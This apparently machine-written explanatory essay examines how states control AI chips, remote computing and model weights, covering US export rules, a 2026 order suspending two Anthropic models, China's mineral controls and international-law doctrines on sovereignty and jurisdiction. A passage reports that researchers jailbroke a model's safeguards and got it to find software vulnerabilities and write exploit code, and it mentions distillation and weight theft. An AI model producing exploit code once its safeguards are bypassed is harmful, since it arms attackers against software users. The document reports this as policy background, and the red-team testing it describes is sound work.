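# National control over AI compute and models: justification in international law and in morality

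## What is being controlled, and what it means to justify control

National control over AI compute and models means that governments decide who may buy AI chips, rent computing power or use the most capable AI systems. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its rules now also cover data centres in other countries and models that foreign customers use over the internet. China has its own controls, and almost everyone else depends on what these two states allow. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems.

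Governments defend these decisions by appealing to sovereignty and national security. Both appeals mix law with morality, but a state may misuse a legal power or do good without legal authority. Whether existing international law justifies control over AI, or control needs separate moral grounds, depends on what a state controls and what "justifies" means.

### Chips, rented computing power and weights

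*Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Training produces a model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

AI chips are physical goods, so a state can require a licence to export those above a set performance threshold. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) attributes the persistence of controls on compute to their compatibility with older enforcement systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains in more detail the physical features that make compute controllable. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they fill buildings and use a lot of electricity, and regulators can count chips and measure their speed. The supply chain is also very narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC,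 makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A government with authority over one of these companies has leverage over every buyer further down the chain.

An exporting state's control over chips is strongest at the border. Once a chip has arrived in another country, the exporting state has no official on site to monitor it, and the new owner can resell it or let others use it remotely.

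Most users of AI chips rent them. The customer sends instructions over a network to a data centre, where the chips do the work and send back the results. The chip crossed a border once, when the operator installed it, but the rented computing power never crosses one in a form that a customs officer could inspect. The operator can still withhold it quite easily, if necessary by unplugging the machine, but may be a company in a third country that has no quarrel with the customer.

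Export law developed around shipments and has fitted remote access to computing power badly. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, did not count cloud computing services as exports. The bill it describes would give the agency power over remote access. BIS (2025) had already warned, however, that access to advanced chips for training AI models might need authorisation where the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other states under an American arms embargo. In November 2026, without waiting for the bill, the agency imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in those states. The requirement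 still applies to hardware, although BIS (2026) described its aim as bringing protections on remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

Weights pose a different problem because they are a file. Copying them costs almost nothing, and deleting the original does not recall the copies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* borrows the phrase "copy problem" for this. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. The United States had the same difficulty with encryption software in the 1990s. It classified strong encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the restrictions. Encryption programs run on any laptop, however, while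 leading AI models need much more powerful hardware. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model had 2.8 trillion parameters, and few of the people free to download it would have had the machines to run it. Controls on chips may therefore still limit who can use published weights.

Many leading developers never publish their models' weights. They keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an interface, so a model is as easy to shut off as a rented chip. After an American order in June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling two models for all its customers.

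These physical differences mean that policing remote access and controlling weights that are already public need more justification than stopping a shipment. A state that stops a shipment declines to hand something over. When it polices remote access, it tells people abroad what they may do with machines they already own, and to control public weights it would have to restrain what people everywhere do with a file on their own computers. A defence of export licensing therefore does not automatically extend to these other controls.

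### Four powers under one name

In international law, *sovereignty* is a state's supreme authority within its territory and its independence from other states. Writers on AI policy usually use the word differently. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines the term as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) uses "sovereign AI" to mean a policy of putting models, infrastructure and data under domestic control. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI and concludes that almost no country can fully control every layer, from minerals to applications. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) also treats sovereignty over data, compute, models and norms as a matter of degree.

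All of these definitions describe a capacity, which states can have in different amounts. Legal sovereignty does not vary, or not in the same way. Luxembourg is legally as sovereign as the United States, and its lack of a chip factory does not change that. Likewise, a state's ability to cut off half the world from a model is no evidence that it has a right to do so.

People also disagree about whose control the phrase refers to. Tanner and colleagues contrast China's "cyber sovereignty", meaning state control over information and providers, with a European usage that includes choice and agency for society as a whole. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, cites a review of 341 publications on data sovereignty, which found that the debate centres on meaningful control but that there is no agreement on who should have it or over what. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey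 and colleagues, 2026) documents the "sovereign" clouds, language models and AI factories that companies now offer governments, and warns that these companies may end up defining what "sovereign" means.

For questions of justification it helps to drop the phrase and name the power that a state is claiming.

- **Regulating AI at home.** Chinese law requires chatbots to adhere to "core socialist" values.
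- **Stopping exports.** Since November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and Brazil, among other countries.
- **Governing conduct abroad.** Suppose a data centre in Brazil obtained American chips quite properly and later starts renting a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. Under the American rule of November 2026, that change of use can itself require a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original sale, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
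- **Securing access to AI made elsewhere.** Taiwan spent $7.4 million on a model called TAIDE, which adapts the American company Meta's openly released Llama models to Taiwanese language and facts.

The line between stopping exports and governing conduct abroad is blurry. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports guidance under which the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered, so a subsidiary of a Chinese firm needs a licence wherever it operates. This is formally still a rule about exports, but in practice it treats companies inside other countries differently according to who owns them.

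These powers can conflict, and each side can then appeal to sovereignty. Yew and colleagues use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between *interdependence* sovereignty, which is the ability to regulate what crosses one's borders, and *Westphalian* sovereignty, which is the exclusion of outside authority from one's territory. (Krasner's other two senses are effective control at home and recognition by other states.) The American rule on data centres starts from control over what leaves the United States, but a Brazilian official could reasonably object that it puts American authority inside a building in Brazil. A claim that sovereignty supports the rule, or condemns it, relies on one of these senses without mentioning the other.

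### Lawful, legitimate, right

Critics can question a control on three separate points. The first is whether it is *lawful*, meaning whether it complies with the rules that bind the state. The second is whether the state has *legitimate authority* to impose it, meaning the moral right to exercise power, as distinct from the legal right or the mere ability. The third is whether *this use* of the authority is morally right, which critics can dispute even if they accept that the control is lawful and the authority legitimate.

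A government can make a decision that is lawful and within its authority but still wrong. In a hypothetical case, a government refuses a licence for AI chips that a foreign hospital network has ordered. The refusal is lawful because a statute gives the minister discretion over such licences and no treaty with the buyer's country forbids it. On most views, the government is also entitled to make this decision, because it won a fair election and is regulating trade out of its own ports. But the refusal is wrong because the minister based it on the fact that a party donor sells a rival service for reading scans, and patients abroad now wait longer for a diagnosis.

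In a different version of the case, a junta that seized power last month refuses to ship the same chips, and the "hospital network" is a front for a nerve-agent programme. Stopping the shipment is right, although the junta has no moral claim to make that decision. International law would generally still treat the refusal as an act of the state, because who acts for a state depends more on effective control than on how they took power. If a trade treaty had promised open trade in chips, the refusal might even be unlawful unless one of the treaty's exceptions covered it, but it would still be morally right.

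Arguments about AI controls often shift from one of these challenges to another. If a government lawyer shows that no rule prohibits an export ban, that establishes only that the ban is lawful. A critic could still show that it hurts patients abroad, but this would not mean that it breaks any rule. Tran draws on Roberts's argument that digital sovereignty involves a judgment about the legitimacy of control, and observes that governments have formal authority but must still justify each use of it. Tran also warns against letting technical capability substitute for public accountability, as a single "sovereignty score" would.

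### How sovereignty, jurisdiction, treaty and custom fit together

Sovereignty is a status, and *jurisdiction* is the set of legal powers that go with it. The most important one here is *jurisdiction to prescribe*, the power to make rules for persons, things or conduct. A state normally needs some link to what it regulates. Territory is the clearest link, and nationality is another. Under the *protective principle*, a state may also regulate what foreigners do abroad when their conduct is directed against its security. How far these links extend to a chip that left the country two years ago is disputed.

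Enforcement is much more tightly limited. A state may not send its inspectors or police into another country without that country's consent, however good its claim to make the rule. The rule of November 2026 works around this limit. It gives data centres that already serve the companies in question 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States can put pressure on a data centre in Brazil without sending officials there because it controls the next shipment of chips.

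The limits on jurisdiction come mainly from treaties and customary international law. A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds the states that have joined it. The agreements of the World Trade Organization, for instance, restrict export bans among members, but they contain a *security exception* that lets a member depart from its trade obligations to protect essential security interests. *Customary international law* is unwritten and in principle binds all states. It forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*. Without it, even a widespread practice does not become a rule, so the law would not change if fifty governments licensed AI chips only because licensing suited them.

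Customary international law supplies most of what sovereignty means and most of the limits on jurisdiction, which states can tighten or loosen among themselves by treaty. National law is separate from both custom and treaties. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 binds American exporters and gives officials their powers, but Congress cannot create an American right against Brazil by passing a law. A government can also have legal power without the practical ability to use it. Tran describes a government that has undoubted jurisdiction over a public service but cannot leave its cloud provider without disrupting the service, because the software, the data and the staff's training are all tied to that provider.

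States made nearly all of this law before anyone rented AI chips by the hour, so on many points it contains no specific rule.

### The main positions

Those who think existing law is sufficient argue that the absence of a specific rule leaves states free to impose controls, because a sovereign state may decide what leaves its territory and what its companies supply unless it has accepted a rule to the contrary. Others appeal to state practice, arguing that controls gain standing as governments adopt them openly, coordinate them through export control regimes and accept them from one another.

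Critics of both views hold that legal permission does not settle the moral question, because the law could permit a control that the people under it have no good reason to accept. Some philosophers seek a moral justification in *self-determination*, the right of a people to decide for itself how it is governed, and in *territorial rights*, a state's rights to make law in a territory, control its borders and govern its resources. Cosmopolitans answer that people outside the border count too, and that a state owes them a justification when it cuts them off from something they need. Defenders of a security rationale argue from a government's duty to protect its population that a serious enough threat can justify control even over conduct abroad. They must then say who may judge whether the threat is real.

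## The controls states now impose on chips, remote computing and models

American controls on AI began with hardware bound for China. In four years they have spread to other countries and to rented computing power. For eighteen days in June 2026, they also covered the use of two models by any foreigner anywhere. China has introduced its own controls on the minerals that go into chips and on AI technology developed on its territory.

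### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting Chinese access to advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and the means of making them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised that rule. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and to more chipmaking equipment.

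The Biden administration went much further in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. A short list of favoured places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, got easier terms (JD Supra reproduces the list). Many other countries got a fixed allocation of computing power. According to the Bureau's guidance, chips licensed for a data centre in one of these countries counted against that country's allocation, unless the operator had an approved status with its own allocation.

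The Diffusion Rule also created a control on model weights under the classification 4E091. It covered unpublished weights if training the model had taken 10^26 operations or more. It also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

None of this had much practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

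American officials had presumed that they would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they began to judge applications for some commercial chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case and subject to conditions. By the spring of 2026, American export law controlled chips and had a dormant control on weights, but it had no rule for people who only used a model over the internet.

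### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, and the government doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, and a public rule often followed.

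This letter was far broader. Anthropic now needed a licence before it exported or transferred either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". The second phrase covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some Anthropic employees.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

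The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The explanation emerged from the two sides' public statements. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

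The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but outsiders with access to the other models could check such a comparison, and the government published no competing analysis.

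Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, since a safeguard may be very good by the industry's standards and still leave a risk that a government won't accept.

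Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but the law does not require their agreement for an "is informed" letter.

The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, the same evening. The company objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process.

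The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. So Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, though only for approved users. On 30 June Commerce ended the controls on both models, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the order as revoked from that date. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic continued to discuss with the government who else might have it.

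By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it reported blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. Anthropic presented these promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, not as terms the government had imposed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

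An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer take part. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Whether using a model is an "export"

The Commerce Department's power under these laws covers exports and certain related transfers. The letter could therefore bind Anthropic's dealings with ordinary customers only if letting a foreigner use a model counts as one of these. If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract and receives an answer, it isn't obvious what, if anything, Anthropic has exported.

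Anthropic has not exported the weights, which never leave its servers. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself, but a control on them would affect hardly anyone outside the company. It would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, because American law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*.

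A model's answer does cross the border. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, might fall under that definition. Advice on a contract plainly would not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter named the two models but did not mention particular outputs, and restricted access before any output existed. BIS has taken the view that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

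The last issue is access, where the government's own past statements counted against it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export as long as the foreigners received no code or controlled technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Mayer Brown also reads the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

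The government's best reply concerns *distillation*, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, access begins to look like a slow way of handing over the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. With effort, an engineer can work back from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The comparison is good, but it applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because the ordinary definition of an export does cover sending object code abroad.

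The letter also went further than one of its two legal grounds allowed. The regulation on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis to the worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement based on that worry. The Harvard essay also mentions an exception for already widely available software, which Anthropic could plausibly have invoked.

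The law behind the Treasury's sanctions might not have helped either. The Treasury already uses it to bar the supply of some cloud services to Russia, but the law forbids controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

Writing on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use was an export. The Harvard essay, written with the text available, called the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, likewise described the order as a significant new application of export powers. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it went beyond what Congress had authorised. The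 government withdrew the order a week later.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The November rule deals with remote access differently, by requiring a licence for the chips themselves. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the old opinions on cloud computing without entirely overturning them.

BIS issued the rule, but according to the agency's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce put the rule into force without the usual round of comments beforehand.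 Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chills will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Iran and North Korea. Sellers and operators have to investigate who owns and controls the companies they serve.

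**The threshold.** "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance*, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*. The calculation is then:

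- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for one H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A 2025 White House estimate supports the rating. It equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The newer H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, according to the Institute for Progress, so the limit for that model is also about 760 chips.

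A cluster of 758 H100s is modest. At full rated speed, it would take a little over two years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. It would take longer in practice, because real clusters run well below their rated speed. A threshold of 758 H100s therefore covers installations much smaller than those that train the leading models, including many that only run finished models.

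If two data centres share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a single system, their computing power counts together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. For example, two linked sites that each provide 400 H100s to a Chinese company supply about 12.7 million TPP together and need a licence. Without the link, each site would count separately at about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the limit.

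Export rules often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster point out that this allowance does not apply here, so a covered American chip stays covered even inside a foreign-made server. The 90-day grace period for data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold ends on 17 February 2027. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because BIS considers them a smaller threat. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

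Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence. This requirement does not depend on the 12,000,000 threshold or on any Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies it by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

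Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the seller files monthly reports. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without the licence that a Malaysian-owned one needs.

Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system. Companies risk being put on the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign firms to which sellers need special permission to export. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in the restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

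**The end of the weights classification.** The November rule extended US controls on chips. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including classification 4E091, the only entry on the US control list written for model weights. The *foreign direct product rule* for advanced chips, which covers chips made abroad with certain American technology, still applies worldwide.

### China's controls on minerals and companies

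China has the most leverage further up the supply chain, in rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and chip-making equipment. On 9 October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced controls that extended to trade between foreign companies. A manufacturer outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. The ministry would review applications case by case for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses.

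The 0.1 per cent provision was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but China and the United States agreed a trade truce first, and on 7 November the ministry suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026. The suspension did not cover the separate April 2025 controls on exports of several rare earths from China itself.

China has also claimed some authority over AI companies that move abroad. In December 2025 the American company Meta announced it was buying Manus, an AI agent developer that had started in China and moved to Singapore. In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment. A review on those grounds implies that technology developed in China can remain subject to Chinese export law after its owner moves abroad.

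## The case that existing sovereignty law is enough

No treaty gives states a specific power to control AI chips or models. Lawyers who think existing law is sufficient reply that states don't need one. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state has authority over the people and things in its territory.
2. It may use this authority as it chooses unless a rule of international law forbids it.
3. No general rule obliges it to trade with other states.
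4. AI companies, data centres and chips come under this authority like anything else in the territory.

If this is right, a government that refuses to export a chip, or orders a company on its soil to stop serving foreigners, doesn't need a rule of international law that permits it to do so. Anyone who objects must identify the rule it broke.

### Freedom unless a rule forbids it

The usual definition of territorial authority dates from 1928, when the Swiss jurist Max Huber arbitrated a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over the island of Palmas. He defined sovereignty between states as independence, which, over a part of the globe, means the right to carry out the functions of a state there "to the exclusion of any other State". CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence, calls this definition widely accepted.

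The idea that states are free unless a rule stops them comes from the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas, and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch. France objected, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction, while Turkey argued that it had jurisdiction unless a rule took it away.

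The Court agreed with Turkey in 1927. In the judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, the judges reasoned that the law binding on states comes from their own free will, so "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". They held that a state may not exercise its power inside another country unless a treaty or custom permits this, but that on its own territory it may apply its laws to events abroad, with "a wide measure of discretion" that only specific prohibitions limit. The Court found no prohibition that protected Demons, partly because the deaths occurred on the Turkish ship, which it treated for this purpose like Turkish territory.

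The Court therefore held only that Turkey broke no rule of international law by prosecuting Demons. The presumption of freedom was a step in its reasoning. The judges also divided equally, and Huber, then the Court's President, decided the case with his casting vote.

Lawyers have criticised the presumption ever since. Judge Loder, dissenting, thought that a state infringed another's sovereign rights if it applied its criminal law to a foreigner's offence on the other's territory. In 2002 three judges of the International Court of Justice wrote in a separate opinion that the presumption marked the high-water mark of laissez-faire in international relations. Governments also reversed the Court's result for collisions on the high seas. Under treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982, only the accused's own state or the flag state of the accused's ship may prosecute. These treaties do little to undermine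 the presumption, though, because states that disliked a freedom agreed to prohibit it, which is how the Court had supposed international law works.

Serdy (2026) defends the judgment. He reads a 2020 arbitration as implicitly confirming it. In that case, Italian soldiers on an Italian merchant ship had shot two Indian fishermen whom they mistook for pirates, and the tribunal found that India, as well as Italy, had jurisdiction. Serdy, a former government official, also reckons that states are "positivists 98% of the time", meaning that they consider themselves bound only by rules they have accepted. But he concedes that modern textbooks give a limited list of situations in which a state *has* jurisdiction over events abroad, and that states are subject to far more prohibitions than in 1927. He also concedes that the absence of a rule against doing something is not a positive right to do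 it, so it doesn't excuse a state that breaks some other obligation.

Most of this criticism concerns how far a state's laws reach beyond its borders. A state that stops a crate of chips at its own port is acting within its own territory, and Loder and the majority would have agreed on that point. The presumption helps much less when two states claim freedom over the same thing. If Brazil is free to let a data centre in São Paulo serve a Chinese company, and the United States is free to forbid it, the principle that restrictions "cannot be presumed" doesn't settle which state the data centre's owner should obey.

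### No duty to trade

The best authority for a state's right to refuse exports is *Nicaragua v. United States*, a case the United States lost. In the 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and mined Nicaraguan ports. It also stopped aid in April 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent in September 1983 and banned trade with the country on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua argued that these economic measures together amounted to intervention in its internal affairs, though its counsel admitted that some were lawful individually.

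In its judgment of 27 June 1986, the International Court of Justice held that a state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion to influence matters that another state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. The Court found that American support for the contras met this test, but it was "unable to regard" American economic measures against Nicaragua as a breach of the customary principle of non-intervention. It added that, without a treaty or other specific obligation, a state is "not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees ...".

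The trade embargo was still unlawful under the two countries' 1956 Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation, which guaranteed freedom of commerce and required either side to give a year's notice before ending the treaty. Washington gave notice on the day the embargo began. The Court held by twelve votes to three that the embargo breached the treaty, and it found that the treaty's security exception did not excuse it. The cuts to aid and to the sugar quota did not breach the treaty. This illustrates Serdy's warning: the United States was free under customary law to stop trading, but that freedom was no defence once it had promised otherwise.

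Critics of AI controls can argue that the judgment does not cover every cut-off. The Court gave almost no reasons for its ruling on economic measures and limited it to the measures "here complained of", so a later court might treat a more damaging cut-off differently. Nicaragua could look for other buyers for its sugar, but a government that runs hospitals and tax offices on one foreign AI model could lose those services in an evening and have no replacement for months.

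Even then, the government would have to show coercion. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models probably wouldn't qualify, because the officials behind it were worried about a jailbreak and demanded nothing from Canada or Japan. The rule of November 2026 comes closer, because its threats against countries that tolerate evasion pressure other governments to change how they regulate. But Washington openly wanted to change Nicaragua's policies too, and the Court still didn't count the embargo as intervention.

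The rule protects any state that has something to withhold. In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and under the Court's later reasoning they were free to do so unless a treaty required them to keep selling.

### Data centres as part of the territory

Governments have already agreed to apply territorial authority to computer networks. In a 2015 report to the United Nations, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states have jurisdiction over information and communications infrastructure in their territory. This clearly includes data centres. In a 2021 United Nations report, a second group, from 25 governments, reaffirmed this jurisdiction and added that states exercise it by, among other things, "setting policy and law" and protecting the infrastructure from threats.

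These reports are not binding, and the experts were thinking about cyberattacks, not chip sales. They are still good evidence that the major powers do not consider digital technology exempt from territorial law. Brazil, Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, which now need American licences for advanced chips, could also quote these passages against American rules about data centres on their soil. Brazil had an expert in both groups, Malaysia in the first, and Indonesia and Singapore in the second.

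The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law by independent experts, reaches the same conclusion. In the passage CCDCOE quotes, the experts wrote that a state has "sovereign authority with regard to the cyber infrastructure, persons, and cyber activities" in its territory, subject to its international obligations. The German government claims regulatory, enforcement and judicial power over both the infrastructure and the people using it, and names human rights law among the limits on that power.

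A state's authority over people and machines is enough to cover model weights, as long as the weights stay in its territory. The government can give orders to the developer and to the operator of the server that holds them. When someone in another country downloads a copy, that copy is on a machine under another state's authority, and the first government's territorial claim does not cover it.

### The dispute about whether sovereignty is a rule

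Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace, which at first seems to threaten the case that existing law is enough. The Tallinn experts concluded that a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another's sovereignty, a prohibition that *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* treats as the most significant red line in this area of law. Others think sovereignty is only a principle that guides states, and that breaking it is not in itself a legal wrong. CCDCOE traces this view to two American government lawyers writing in a private capacity. The UK government has adopted a version of it, arguing that the general concept of sovereignty does not by itself prohibit any cyber conduct beyond what the ban on intervention covers. Kułaga (2024), in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, finds states on both sides.

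The disagreement is about what one state may do to computers in another. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, shows this by asking how each camp would treat the theft of model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an American model, the developer still has the original, and it works as well as before.

France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to a country's computer systems is unlawful, so for them the theft of an AI model this way is a violation. Japan and most Western states accept that sovereignty is a rule but look for physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions, and copying a file usually causes none of these. Britain would find it even harder to object, because the theft doesn't force any government to change a decision. The United States has avoided taking a position. Kurosaki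 argues that the United States and Britain kept the law loose to protect their own spying, which left their AI companies exposed.

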